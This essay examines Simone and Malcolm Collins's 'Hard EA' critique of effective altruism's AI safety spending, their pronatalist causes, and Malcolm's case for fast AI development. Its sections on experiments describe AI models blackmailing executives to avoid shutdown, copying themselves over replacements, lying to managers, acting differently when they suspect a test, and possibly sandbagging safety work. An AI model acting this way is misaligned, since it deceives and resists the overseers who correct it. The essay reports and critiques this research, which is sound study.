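# Hard EA: Simone and Malcolm Collins's critique of effective altruism's AI safety priorities

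## What is Hard EA, and who is behind it?

Hard EA, short for hard effective altruism, is a rival version of effective altruism that Simone and Malcolm Collins promote on their podcast and at the website HardEA.org. The Collinses are American writers and pronatalists, meaning they campaign for people to have more children. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good, and then act on what they find. The Collinses accuse mainstream EA, meaning the movement's established organisations, funders and forums, of signalling virtue instead of producing results. They also criticise the weight that mainstream EA gives to AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control.

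### How effective altruists choose causes

Effective altruism began with charities that work on global poverty, where a donor can try to measure what a dollar achieves. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that this side of the movement has saved about 340,000 lives, mostly of young children in poor countries. The charities counted in that estimate hand out bednets, malaria medicine and vitamin A, and pay families to vaccinate their babies.

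Comparing two malaria charities is fairly easy. Comparing malaria with factory farming or nuclear war is not, and for that effective altruists use a three-part test. They ask of each cause area (a broad problem that donors weigh against others) how much good solving it would do, how far extra effort would go towards solving it, and how little effort it already gets. The usual names for these are importance, tractability and neglectedness. Written as a product, the test looks like this:

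good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

The middle units cancel, so the result is an estimate of good per dollar. Suppose two problems would do equal good if solved, but the world spends $1 billion a year on the first and $10 million on the second. An extra $1 million raises spending on the first by 0.1% and on the second by 10%. Even if the second problem is ten times harder to make progress on, the money does ten times as much good there. Because the three terms multiply, an error in any of them changes the estimate by the same proportion, and a tractability close to zero brings the estimate close to zero even when the other two terms are high.

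Longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a leading moral priority, changes the first term. Its proponents argue that far more people may live in the future than are alive now, that their lives matter as much as ours, and that some events in this century could decide whether they live at all or how well. On this view, a catastrophe that kills everyone is much worse than one that kills nearly everyone, because only the first also prevents all later generations from existing. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's leading figures, made the case to a general audience in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*.

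AI safety did well on this test. If a future AI system could escape human control and cause extinction, the problem is enormously important, and it was neglected in the early 2010s, when only a handful of people worked on it full time. The case for tractability was always weaker. Nobody can count averted AI catastrophes the way GiveWell counts averted malaria deaths, so the estimate rests on judgement. The case for AI safety doesn't strictly require longtermism, since anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few decades can worry about it on behalf of people already alive.

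Mainstream effective altruists disagree considerably about the AI safety priority that the Collinses attack. Olvera complains that the public now knows the movement for the claim that AI will kill everyone, a view that many members do not hold, even among those who work on AI safety. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, an essay from inside the movement, describes a split between people who think EA is fading as AI safety becomes a separate movement and people who want to return to global health and animal welfare. The essay argues for a third course, in which EA takes on the whole transition to a world with human-level AI, well beyond traditional safety work.

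### The Collinses' books, foundation, school and podcast

The couple first built an audience with the Pragmatist's Guide books. The early volumes covered life, relationships and sexuality. Two later ones covered governance and what the Collinses call crafting religion, by which they mean designing a culture that will last. Clearer Thinking (2023), a podcast that interviewed them that May, credited them with five books and introduced them as drivers of the pronatalist movement who wanted to warn of a "hard landing" on demographic collapse. The Collinses use "demographic collapse" to mean a fast, sustained fall in population caused by low birth rates.

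Their non-profit is the Pragmatist Foundation, which Simone Collins describes as "dedicated to helping the world think more pragmatically." Cause IQ, a database of American non-profits, lists three programmes for it (book publishing, school development and pronatalist advocacy) and no employees in 2023, with Simone as unpaid executive director. Revenue that year was $432,865 and expenses were $9,779.

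The school is the Collins Institute for the Gifted, which offers secondary education to students who do well directing their own learning. They can study at home or board. Simone says they learn the way doctoral students do.

Pronatalist.org is the advocacy arm. HOPE not hate, a British campaign group that investigated the couple, calls it their non-profit organisation and reports that it had its own chief executive in 2023. But grant records list the Pragmatist Foundation as the charity that received money on its behalf, so it looks more like a project of the foundation than a separate legal entity.

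Most of what the couple say about effective altruism now reaches the public through *Based Camp*, the podcast they have hosted since 2023. Play Podcasts listed 778 episodes by May 2026, roughly 640 hours in total, with a new one nearly every day. Episodes cover subjects from sex and dating to politics and religion. At that pace, the couple are thinking aloud more than presenting a worked-out position, so a passing remark in one episode deserves less weight than a claim they repeat or put in writing.

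### From the EA Forum to a rival label

Malcolm Collins introduced himself on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, as "a long-time EA" and said one of his students had recently talked him into posting. In his profile, he presented his pronatalism, or concern about birth rates, as a way to help EA. He wanted to preserve the kind of person who becomes an effective altruist, because he thought EA's ideas lead such people to have fewer children and that the movement would extinguish itself as a result.

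Malcolm's status as an insider is open to question. He has made four comments on the Forum and has 6 points of karma, the site's tally of readers' votes, while Simone has minus 21. Their own profiles list no positions at the movement's central organisations. Their connections were social and financial. Malcolm says that large numbers of effective altruists came to the couple's parties, and the financial tie is documented.

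In the second half of 2022, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended a $482,000 general support grant to Pronatalist.org, with the Pragmatist Foundation as the receiving charity. The money came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the largest private donors to AI safety. The fund, which has no big endowment of its own, collects applications, has a changing group of independent assessors judge them, and passes recommendations to donors, mainly Tallinn. Assessors use the donors' priorities as a guide but may go outside them.

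The grant was the sixth largest of the 28 that the fund lists for that round, and made up about 5% of a total near $9.5 million. The largest grant, $2,179,000, went to the Alignment Research Center, which works on making AI systems pursue the goals and values their makers intend, a problem known as alignment. So the people who ran one of the main channels for AI safety money thought falling birth rates were worth some funding in 2022, though they put four and a half times as much into a single alignment group. Pronatalist.org does not appear in the fund's two 2023 rounds or in its 2026 main round, which is set to distribute $63.64 million, much of it for AI safety.

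The grant may have provided nearly all of the Pragmatist Foundation's funding. Cause IQ lists one contribution to it from another non-profit, $50,000 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, where the Survival and Flourishing Fund keeps an account for its donors' money. That contribution and the Pragmatist Foundation's 2023 revenue add up to $482,865, which is within $1,000 of Tallinn's grant. This could be a coincidence, but it seems more likely that the grant was paid in two instalments.

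The couple's break with EA first shows in Simone's comments on the EA Forum. Defending a 2022 post in which they proposed demographic collapse as a cause area, she wrote that EA risked becoming "overly focused on performative progressivism", a politics in which nobody's feelings may be hurt. She presented their cause as a chance to return to problems that matter more but earn less praise. This complaint later became central to Hard EA, but when Simone made it here, she still hoped to change the movement.

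### What the Collinses mean by "hard"

The couple explain the name in *Understanding The Morality of the Elite Technocrat*, a Based Camp episode about MacAskill and Amanda Askell, a philosopher who works on the character of Anthropic's AI models. Simone says that Malcolm created Hard EA to separate goodness as moral display from benevolence judged pragmatically, which Malcolm calls "actual goodness." The definition used here comes from that exchange, not from HardEA.org.

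Taken alone, it hardly marks out a rival. Effective altruists have always said that results count and good intentions do not, and the whole apparatus of importance, tractability and neglectedness exists to enforce the point. Read this way, Hard EA is an accusation that the movement has stopped doing what it promised. The song that closes the episode takes that line: EA was once bold and has "capitulated" to what it used to hate. The lyrics name falling fertility and dysgenics as problems it now ducks, and dismiss AI safety as "a shiny show". (Dysgenics is the contested claim that a population's inherited traits get worse over time because the wrong people have more children.)

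The rest of the episode disputes what "good" means. It starts from a 2015 article in which Askell and MacAskill argued that killing predators such as Cecil, a lion shot by an American hunter, might spare other animals from suffering. Malcolm thinks anyone who reaches that conclusion should question the premise that suffering is bad in itself. He argues that pain and pleasure are only feelings that helped our ancestors leave more surviving offspring. He compares people who base their morality on these feelings to a paperclip maximiser, an AI in a thought experiment whose only goal is to make paperclips and which never questions that goal.

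This would fundamentally change the three-part test. Most effective altruists measure importance largely in deaths and suffering averted, and if suffering has no moral standing of its own, importance must be measured by something else. The Collinses seem to use survival. Simone says that people whose outlook does not track practical outcomes "just die out", and Malcolm criticises Askell's equal concern for strangers and relatives because he thinks a culture that holds it is unlikely to last.

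Evolution gave us both the wish for descendants and the fear of pain, so if an evolutionary origin discredits one, it should discredit the other. Simone's point about dying out does not resolve this difficulty, because it predicts which values will be common in the future without showing that they are worth holding.

"Pragmatic" also describes a way of arguing. Malcolm accuses MacAskill and Askell of treating whether a custom should persist as an ethical question and never looking for the practical reason it arose. MacAskill once wrote an article asking why husbands should not take their wives' names. Malcolm would answer that societies where women join their husbands' families do far better than societies where men join their wives'. He cites no study in the episode, and the two kinds of society differ in many other ways, so his claim is a hypothesis by the standard of evidence that GiveWell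 applies to a bednet charity.

Still, the Collinses place the philosophers MacAskill and Askell close to their own "team" and say that only missing information separates the two pairs. Malcolm urges right-wing listeners not to attack people like them, because he thinks that when someone changes their mind on one issue, their own side will turn on them and they will start to question the rest of their views.

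It is uncertain when Hard EA launched. Malcolm's Forum profile, which describes two books published by May 2023 as unfinished, does not mention it. This suggests that the label came after the profile was written. The site was running by the time of the episode on MacAskill and Askell, and Simone said it did not need rebuilding.

It is even less clear whether Hard EA has made grants. Malcolm says in the same episode that "we've directly funded" work on extending the years in which people can have children, but he gives no recipient or sum and does not say that the money was given under the Hard EA name. Any grants the couple made through the Pragmatist Foundation in 2023 were small, since the foundation spent less than $10,000 in total that year.

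## Why do the Collinses think effective altruism gets AI safety wrong?

The Collinses argue about AI safety mostly in conversation, over many podcast episodes, so any orderly version of their case is partly a reconstruction. They say that the people who work on AI safety are showing off, talk mostly to each other, and have too few children to pass on their values. Malcolm also thinks that the usual argument for an AI catastrophe is mistaken and that trying to restrain AI makes a catastrophe more likely. The criticisms of the people could all be true even if the danger is real, so the Collinses' case depends mostly on the argument about AI.

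### Do effective altruists fund AI safety for applause?

In the song that ends the episode on Amanda Askell, Collins and Collins accuse the movement of "funding the theatrics" of AI safety "without a plan". They seem to argue that effective altruists, like most people, drift towards causes their friends admire. Warning about AI wins admiration, while talking about birth rates or inherited traits invites hostility, so AI safety gets more money than the evidence supports and demographic collapse gets almost none.

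Praise plausibly influences what any close-knit movement funds, but it's less clear that AI safety has been the easy way to get it. Most people thought the subject was eccentric when effective altruists took it up, and it still makes enemies. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump call the safety community "doomers" and accuse it of impeding American progress. The Collinses could answer that the praise that matters comes from inside EA, and they may have a point, since a job in AI safety does carry status there. But people's motives for funding AI safety are not evidence about whether it deserves the money.

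The couple also think some of the wider public's hostility to AI is performative. *Did Woke 2.0 Already Fail?* describes anti-AI feeling on the left as a new culture war, in which those who take part are choosing to become a "permanent underclass". It lists their complaints as lost skills, job losses, bias, surveillance and the use of other people's work as training data. The list omits loss of human control over AI, which is the main worry in EA. So even if the online backlash is performative, we can infer little from that about EA's reasons.

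### Is the circle around AI ethics closed to outsiders?

Simone's main evidence that people in alignment are insular is a dinner she and Malcolm hosted in New York when alignment was first becoming a big topic. They invited several alignment people and a woman who led a community of female AI programmers, and neither side had heard of the other. Simone concludes that people in alignment are "not even engaging with AI programmers."

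Malcolm also complains about Askell, who once posted that it was bizarre for fairly techno-utopian people to respond to falling fertility by calling for a return to the 1950s, when they could be talking about artificial wombs or AI-assisted childcare. Malcolm replies that he and Simone promote these technologies, and infers that she has never looked at their movement. But her post criticised that response without naming the Collinses, and some pronatalists do want a return to tradition.

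The same episode also contains a good deal of evidence against the charge. Simone says people she knows whose AI ethics work she respects have found the team behind Claude, Anthropic's AI model, more responsive than any other. She cautions that the people Anthropic's alignment team received warmly were themselves part of EA, and that she hasn't looked into how the company treats outsiders. Malcolm reads out Askell's advice that everyone should read more centrist writing as a check on partisanship, and her argument that people should treat their opponents' moral views as sincere convictions. He finds much of this sensible. One dinner some years ago is weak evidence for a general claim about the field, and the programmer at the table hadn't heard of alignment either.

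A better argument that the AI safety movement is insular would start with its financial ties to AI companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that Anthropic took early investment from the movement's most influential donors, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, whose money also went to the Collinses' own project in 2022. Some of the people who fund warnings about AI have therefore also invested in a company that builds it. A commenter on *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing*, an EA Forum post, says that a significant group within EA and AI safety defends the big AI companies because its members benefit financially or hope to work there. This is one person's opinion, given without figures, but it describes a conflict of interest that outsiders could investigate, and the dinner story does not.

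Malcolm says that safety researchers have neglected coexistence with AI. William MacAskill made a similar complaint in 2025 from inside the effective altruism movement. He thinks that AI could soon compress a century of change into about a decade, and that hardly anyone has worked out what a good society would look like afterwards, including how humans and AI systems should live together.

### Can a movement with few children pass on its values?

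In the Askell episode, the Collinses extend Malcolm's old worry about EA's birth rate to the people shaping AI. They argue that a culture whose members don't have children can't pass on its values, however carefully those members reason about the future. The argument assumes that people get their values mainly from their parents and that effective altruists have fewer children than their neighbours, but Malcolm gives no birth rates for them in the episode.

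Malcolm doesn't seem to believe that values pass mainly through families. He tells his listeners that people like Askell will "deconvert" if they encounter enough new information, which means that argument can change adults' values. EA grew by recruiting adults. Simone mentions the Shakers, a Christian sect that gave up sex. Their history shows that a movement with few children can survive for a long time, but only if it keeps persuading people. They relied on converts and adopted children, lasted for more than two centuries, and dwindled almost to nothing when the converts stopped coming.

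There is also a difficulty peculiar to this example. Askell works on the character of a model that talks to millions of people, which is a way of passing on values without having children. Malcolm says that it matters who controls AI ethics, and it can only matter if values spread through AI systems as well as through families. (Askell says she treats her political views as a possible source of bias, and that it would be inappropriate to train models to adopt them.)

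The philosophy isn't hostile to large families in principle. Simone calls MacAskill "famously" pronatalist and says he argues for having children in a big section of his book. If AI transforms society within a few years, differences in birth rates between subcultures will have very little time to matter.

### Malcolm's argument against an AI catastrophe

The argument Malcolm rejects starts from the expectation that AI progress won't stop at the human level. *The Problem*, which makes the case for extinction risk, predicts that AI with human-level generality would quickly lead to superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at everything, including science and war. It cites Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, who called a 10% chance of human extinction within 20 years a reasonable number and on another occasion put the risk above 50%.

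Nate Soares discussed what such a system would want in an interview with Greenberg (2025), *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*. Developers train these systems rather than writing their goals line by line, so a system may end up with drives that nobody chose. Even an AI that was indifferent to people, rather than hostile, could kill everyone as a side effect of what it was doing, much as builders destroy an anthill. The idea of instrumental convergence explains why it might resist correction. Whatever an AI's final goal is, staying switched on and gaining resources will usually help it reach that goal.

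Malcolm has opposed this picture since at least September 2023, when the couple released *AI Safety Orgs are Going to Get Us All Killed!* According to the summary on Metacast, a podcast app, he argued for developing human-level AI faster, because a more advanced AI is less likely to see humanity as a threat and will converge on "a universal utility function", a single set of goals that any advanced mind would reach. He filled in the reasoning in later episodes, and it goes roughly like this:

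1. Language models came out of fairly simple algorithms and enormous amounts of data. Nobody designed their intelligence; in Simone's view, people discovered it.
2. Human brains also work by predicting what comes next, so brains and language models have a similar architecture.
3. Minds with similar architectures behave more and more alike as they become more capable. Malcolm calls this "utility convergence".
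4. An advanced AI will therefore act much as a person would, and will turn on people mainly when they threaten it.
5. Restricting AI is such a threat, so the safer course is to build it quickly and treat it as an ally.

For the second step, Malcolm Collins cites real neuroscience, including a finding that language models could predict nearly all of the explainable variation in people's neural responses to sentences. He exaggerates when he says the mainstream view in his old field is that the brain is a token predictor, since predictive coding is a prominent theory but not a settled one. Even if he's right, the studies are about how brains process language and other input, not what people want, and the argument depends on the AI's motives resembling ours.

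I think most readers would agree that the argument fails at the third step, because humans have nearly identical brain architecture and still hold values different enough to go to war over.

 

Malcolm also says that language models lack our biological drive towards pleasure and counts this in their favour, but it is equally a reason to doubt that their goals will match ours. His own paperclip comparison raises the same doubt. If humans almost never look past what evolution programmed them to want, it isn't obvious why an AI would look past its training.

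### What the experiments found

Malcolm relies heavily on *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study in which Anthropic's researchers gave AI models control of a fictional company's email. A model would learn that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Most models threatened to expose the affair. In an episode on the study, the Collinses read out blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4, 95% for Google's Gemini, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3, and 79% for DeepSeek.

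Malcolm makes several mistakes when he later summarises the study in the Askell episode. He says that Anthropic's own AI would kill a chief executive about 80% of the time and that Askell's team published the study. The 80% figure matches the blackmail rate for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3, which other companies make, and Askell isn't one of the authors. The researchers did run a separate test in which a model could cancel an emergency alert and leave an executive to die, and most of the models were willing to do so. Malcolm is right that models behaved differently when they suspected a test, though the published comparison concerns blackmail. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail 55.1% of the time when it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of the time when it stated that it was in a test.

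His most interesting evidence comes from a variation in which the researchers told the models that the replacement would have the same goals and perform better. A model that wanted to survive only to pursue its goal should have stepped aside, yet Claude Opus 4 still chose blackmail 86% of the time. Malcolm takes this as a sign of human-like self-preservation. He may be partly right, but the researchers suspected a mixture of causes. Some models doubted that the replacement shared their goals, and others hardly considered its goals. Malcolm also claims that models care more about self-preservation as they advance, but Qwen3-235B, one of the newer models in the study, is on his own list of those that rarely chose blackmail when the company threatened to reduce their autonomy.

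Malcolm's second objection concerns tests by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI. In one, a model was told to promote renewable energy and let nothing else matter. It then found a memo saying the company would replace it with a model that put profit first. The model copied itself over its replacement and, when managers asked what had happened, pretended to be the new model. Malcolm says that the tests practically bait the models, and that the original goal is nearly always a good one, such as clean energy, fair trials or ethical supply chains. He suspects a model with a wicked goal wouldn't pursue it for long, because he finds it very hard to make models behave unethically in his own role-playing games.

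The point about bait is fair. Anthropic's researchers say they built scenarios in which a model had no other way to achieve its goal, so the 96% blackmail rate in those scenarios doesn't show how often models blackmail people in ordinary use. The point about good goals is much less comforting than Malcolm suggests. People who worry about alignment mostly imagine a company asking for something good, not for an evil AI. In their scenario, the company describes the goal imperfectly and then finds that the system deceives anyone who tries to correct it, as happened in Apollo's test. Malcolm's experience with role-play also reflects the safety training that companies give their models. In the Askell episode, he says he isn't worried about Anthropic's influence because a user's instructions can override almost any control the company builds in. If so, a malicious user can override the good behaviour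 too.

Good motives wouldn't make a model easy to oversee, either. A model with something like a conscience, which is roughly what Malcolm predicts, might object to a piece of safety research. It could refuse openly, or it could do the work badly without telling the researchers, who might then trust a flawed result.

### Would restraint make AI more dangerous?

The Collinses' claim that safety efforts backfire supports their case more than their doubts about catastrophe do. With about eight billion people alive, even a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, so a donor who thought Malcolm was probably right to doubt catastrophe could still fund AI safety. But if safety work raises the risk, even a donor who finds Hinton's numbers reasonable should stop funding it.

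Malcolm's support for this is that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive 96% of the time when the company planned only to reduce its autonomy, the same rate as when it faced replacement. "AI will fight you on that," he says of such restrictions, and he warns that models are as vindictive as humans and will remember who opposed them. He advises people to make allies of AI systems instead, and hopes that many independent AIs with an interest in their own autonomy would band together to stop any one of them from running out of control. (He and Simone have even proposed a religion for AI systems to bind the alliance.)

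This doesn't seem like a reason to develop AI quickly. If AI systems take revenge on critics and blackmail people who limit them, then building more of them, with more freedom, gives people more to fear. An alliance would also depend on the AIs making sincere pledges, and Apollo's model lied about its goals as soon as honesty put it at a disadvantage. Simone notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the extinction argument, accepts that a superintelligent AI would see rival AIs as a threat and try to stop them. That gives AIs a reason to restrain each other, but not to protect people.

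Malcolm also has a personal stake in the question, because he is building autonomous AI agents and asks listeners for donations and investment. He says he applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund for an AI grant and told it he would use safety protocols only if he got the money. The fund turned him down, and his answer about safety protocols would explain why. Simone jokes that the reason was that they don't live in the right group house in Berkeley, but the same fund had backed their pronatalist work in 2022.

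### Has the money been wasted?

The Collinses offer no financial accounts to show that AI safety money has been wasted. Apart from the song, their clearest statement of this charge is Malcolm's remark that he could have done ten times the work in *Agentic Misalignment* on its researchers' salaries. Yet he uses that study and Apollo's as the main evidence for his own theory of how AI behaves, and he would have much less to say about self-preservation in AI if nobody had paid for safety research.

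AI safety hasn't taken over EA's budget either. When the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced its 2026 grants, it expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million across all its rounds, and its main round alone has since exceeded that estimate. The fund is growing fast, but it depends heavily on Tallinn, who cares most about AI. In global health, GiveWell directs several hundred million dollars a year to charities. Moskovitz's foundation, Coefficient Giving, funds global health, farm animal welfare and AI safety. Showing that AI safety gets too much money would require comparing what the next million dollars would achieve in each of these areas, and the Collinses don't attempt that.

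Effective altruists usually defend the spending by pointing to their record. *The AI people have been right a lot*, a post on the EA Forum, makes this defence in its title. It is a strong defence on the pace of progress, because they were preparing for powerful AI when most people thought it was science fiction. But being right about how fast AI would improve doesn't show that their money helped. A commenter on the post made this point about interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, arguing that companies might have done this research without any safety movement because they have commercial reasons to understand their own products. The commenter also doubted that the research had produced much of value, but admitted to knowing little about the field. Someone replied with a comparison of citation counts and companies' safety ratings. That could show that safety-minded companies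 produce more influential research, but not what they would have done without the movement.

Other critics think EA has backfired in the opposite way. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Shapira interviews Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, who accuses effective altruists and safety researchers of selling out by joining companies racing to build superintelligence. A safety technique can make a model fit to sell, and the sales can pay for a more powerful one. Elmore and Malcolm both think EA's approach to AI could get people killed, but she wants EA to help stop the race, while he wants the race to speed up.

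## What would the Collinses fund instead, and does it outrank AI safety?

The Collinses would put raising birth rates first. They also want money for genetics, new kinds of schools and some AI projects of their own. Their main written argument is *Demographic Collapse*, which they posted on the EA Forum on 30 June 2022 with help from a user called hath. The post seems to predate the name Hard EA.

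### Hard EA's causes

The Collinses recommend far more than they say they have paid for. The causes in this table come from the post and the podcast.

| Cause | Why the Collinses want it | Money so far, by their account |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic collapse | Shrinking populations strain pensions and cities, and small cultures die out | Advocacy through Pronatalist.org, which had a large grant in 2022 |
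| Genetics | To counter what they see as inherited decline, partly by screening embryos | Several donations or investments |
| Longer fertile years | People could have children later in life | "Directly funded" |
| Artificial wombs | Keen families could have more children, and women would no longer have to bear them | Promotion, with no grant mentioned |
| Education | Cheaper schooling makes large families affordable | Their own school |
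| AI | To learn how AI systems behave together and keep them friendly | A game, still under discussion in early 2025 |

In an episode from around the start of 2025, Malcolm Collins said the foundation behind HardEA.org takes donations and proposals from the public and tries to get everything it funds to make money as well as benefit people who never pay for it. He didn't name the genetics projects or say how much they got. He also raised the idea of keeping donors' DNA sequences on file so people in the far future could use them, perhaps as characters in simulations.

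The rule about making money lets a foundation reuse its funds. If it gets back 80 cents of every dollar it spends and spends that again, each dollar eventually pays for $5 of projects. Some good ideas also fall between charity and investment. The Collinses once planned Project Eureka, a pedestrian community built around a school and shared childcare, but found that venture capitalists disliked how much real estate it involved and property investors thought it too risky.

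But the rule excludes most of what effective altruists fund, because the people who benefit can't pay. Families who need bednets have very little money, and future generations can't buy AI safety research. A project that can turn a profit is also more likely to find an investor without the foundation's help, so it does worse on neglectedness.

The spending on fertility is a little odd, because *Demographic Collapse* gave research on fertility treatment a low chance of success. The couple think culture matters far more than biology and that a working market already pays for the research. They did mention another benefit of wider IVF use, that it makes embryos easier to screen, so they may want the genetics projects even if those don't raise the birth rate.

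### Schools, a game and a religion for AI

On his Forum profile, Malcolm Collins lists rebuilding the education system as a core passion, alongside his concern about birth rates. Cost connects the two, because parents who expect to pay for an elite education may stop at one or two children. The Collinses say this was their own biggest worry about having a large family. They think children who miss out on such an education because they had many siblings may choose small families themselves. They also complain that schools turn out interchangeable graduates, who are the easiest workers to automate.

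All of this is plausible, but the Collinses don't estimate how many more children people would have if schooling were cheaper. Their own review of childcare subsidies suggests the number would be small, because cheap childcare raises fertility by much less than they think is necessary. A better school may still deserve funding because it teaches well. In that case, a donor should compare it with other education charities first.

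Malcolm Collins wanted the foundation's first AI project to be a role-playing game in which one AI system directs the story and others play the characters. He thought a team in Brazil could work on it for a year for about $100,000. He hoped the game would earn money and show how AI characters come to behave when many players test them. It might produce some useful observations, but the developer was trying to make the characters more willing to betray the player, because Malcolm finds current models too kind for a good story. That makes the game a poor way to learn how AI systems behave without such pressure.

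The couple also want to give AI systems a religion. Malcolm said in the same episode that language models take up religious ideas easily and that weaker models can convert stronger ones. Once the foundation had money, he planned to train "preacher" models on techno-puritanism, a faith the couple invented, and use them to protect other AI systems from bad ideas. In a February 2026 episode on the subject, the Collinses argued that an AI system needs a religion to keep a stable identity, and that religion would also keep it aligned with future humans, whom they expect to be more religious than people now.

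That expectation follows from their views on birth rates. Religious people have more children, so they should make up a growing share of each new generation. But this change takes generations, while AI companies replace their models within months.

The proposal also fits badly with the couple's forecast. Pronatalist.org paid a researcher to analyse survey data, and the Collinses concluded in *Demographic Collapse* that future Americans would be more tribal, more dogmatic and fonder of strict hierarchy. They called this an "ISIS-ocracy". An AI system that shared such people's outlook would endanger everyone else, and one that followed techno-puritanism would hold beliefs that almost nobody shares. A firmly held creed makes a model harder to talk out of its values. This stability helps if the values are good, but it makes bad values harder to correct.

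### The case for demographic collapse

The Collinses trace falling birth rates mainly to a change in what children cost. On a farm, another child was another pair of hands. Once men and women both worked for wages, another child made the family poorer, and contraception let people choose. Parents who have three or more children now usually need some outside reason to do it, and for most of history religion supplied one. (The couple also blame dating apps, which they think make everyone compete on looks alone.)

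Their most striking example is South Korea. At 0.7 births per woman, each generation is 0.35 times the size of the last, because every child has two parents. Starting with 100 people:

- 100 × 0.35 = 35 children
- 35 × 0.35 = 12.25 grandchildren
- 12.25 × 0.35 ≈ 4.3 great-grandchildren

This assumes that the birth rate stays at 0.7 for about ninety years, that nobody moves in or out, that half of all babies are girls and that all of them live to adulthood. It also compares generations, not whole populations, which would fall more slowly because many parents and grandparents would still be alive. The Collinses admit that projecting any trend forever makes it look like a crisis, and say they do it to show what a rate of 0.7 means.

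South Korea's fertility rate fell about as far as the Collinses expected, to 0.72 in 2023, then rose to 0.75 in 2024, the first rise in nine years. Even at 0.75, 100 people would have only 5.3 great-grandchildren.

Other figures in the post need more correction. The Collinses wrote that India would drop below the replacement rate, about 2.1 births per woman, in 2023, but an Indian government survey had already found a rate of 2.0 by 2021. They expected China's population to halve within 45 years, while the UN's 2024 projections put the halving near the end of the century. The UN also expects world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. In *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries* (2022), Scott Alexander, a blogger with many readers in EA, cited earlier UN projections that the world would have more people in 2100 than it does now. He thought the more serious problem was that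 so many of them would be old.

The Collinses' economic argument is also most convincing on ageing. In *Demographic Collapse*, they imagine a city that spends half its budget on pensions, debt and similar commitments. If its tax base shrinks by 30% and those commitments stay the same, the money left for everything else falls from 50% of the original budget to 20%, a drop of 60%. Services get worse, richer residents leave and the tax base shrinks again. The couple point to Detroit, where pensions and other obligations to workers made up half of an $18 billion debt when the city went bankrupt. As they acknowledge, Detroit shrank because its industry collapsed, not because people stopped having children.

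They go too far in arguing that the whole economy must shrink because productivity grows linearly while population falls exponentially. Productivity usually grows by some percentage each year, so it compounds too. At 1.5 births per woman, the post's figure for the EU, the workforce would eventually fall by about 1% a year without immigration. Productivity growth of 1.5% a year would more than offset that. At South Korea's birth rate, the workforce would fall by more than 3% a year, and ordinary productivity growth would not offset that.

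The Collinses also fear that cultures will die out. The Parsis, a Zoroastrian community of about 50,000 with 0.89 births per woman, could disappear within a few generations. A more uniform world would have fewer ways of thinking to draw on when something goes wrong. It might also be less friendly to women and gay people, since cultures that still have many children tend to be traditional.

William MacAskill shares part of the Collinses' worry about low birth rates. In *What We Owe the Future*, he argues that new ideas get harder to find, so technological progress needs more and more researchers, and a shrinking population will eventually run short of them. If progress stalls after people have invented terrible weapons but before they have good defences, humanity could remain exposed for a very long time. MacAskill explains how low birth rates could lead to catastrophe more clearly than the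 Collinses do, and his argument doesn't depend on which cultures have the children.

More people also means more farmed animals. On their podcast, Collins and Collins read out a passage in which Amanda Askell and MacAskill estimated that 20 billion chickens were born into captivity in 2013, many of them into terrible conditions. That is nearly three for every person then alive. An effective altruist who gives a chicken's suffering any weight may doubt that adding another meat-eater makes the world better. The objection won't persuade Malcolm, who denies that suffering is bad in itself. Others have reason to be wary of it too, because it also counts to some degree against saving a child from malaria.

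### Can anyone raise birth rates?

The Collinses say in *Demographic Collapse* that their cause may be the most tractable in EA. They reason that it isn't a tragedy of the commons, a problem in which everyone gains from a solution but nobody gains by paying for it. Any family can have more children without waiting for anyone else. Yet by their own account each extra child makes the parents poorer, while the taxes that child later pays support everybody's pensions, which is very close to a tragedy of the commons.

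Past attempts to raise birth rates are discouraging. The Collinses think governments would have to raise them by at least 25% over the long term, and they report that Hungary's programme failed and Poland's produced a 6% rise at best. The only policy they credit with a large, fairly undisputed effect is a Soviet tax on people without children, which they consider unrealistic in a democracy. South Korea's government has spent more than $200 billion on raising birth rates since 2006, so the cause as a whole isn't neglected, although few donors fund the approaches the Collinses prefer.

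The Collinses give artificial wombs a high chance of success, along with some chance of bad outcomes. The main obstacle is building a working artificial placenta, and they say research has stalled for almost entire decades for lack of money. They hope a little early EA funding would draw in governments such as South Korea's and Japan's. They also think some states or companies might use the technology to produce children in bulk. An artificial womb would spare women pregnancy, but most of the cost of a child comes after birth.

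The Collinses are just as hopeful about cultural innovation, in which families and communities design traditions that make people want many children. They write that if one family had eight children per generation for eleven generations, its descendants would outnumber everyone alive today. The arithmetic is right (8¹¹ is about 8.6 billion), but the projection holds only if every descendant stays in the culture.

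Alexander once estimated that 80% of children leave Quiverfull, a Christian movement whose members have very large families. If the Collinses' descendants left at the same rate, 1.6 of every eight children would stay, and the eleventh generation would have about 176 members. The couple answer that those who leave take with them whatever made them likely to leave, so each generation should keep more of its children than the last. Even if they're right, eleven generations would take about three hundred years.

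### What if AI arrives first?

One early commenter on *Demographic Collapse* thought AI progress would probably make any population collapse irrelevant. Another expected transformative AI, which could transform the economy and society, in less than 20 years.

The Collinses had already conceded part of this. They called AI "by far the biggest wild card" and wrote that birth rates wouldn't matter if AI caused extinction, and might not matter if it turned out to be benevolent. On LessWrong, a discussion site with close ties to AI safety, Malcolm Collins wrote that collapsing birth rates were probably a big deal "assuming we solve AI alignment". Someone replied that the argument fails even if alignment is solved, because aligned AI would fix the problem just as quickly. On this view, slow problems unrelated to AI deserve attention only as a hedge against AI taking much longer than expected.

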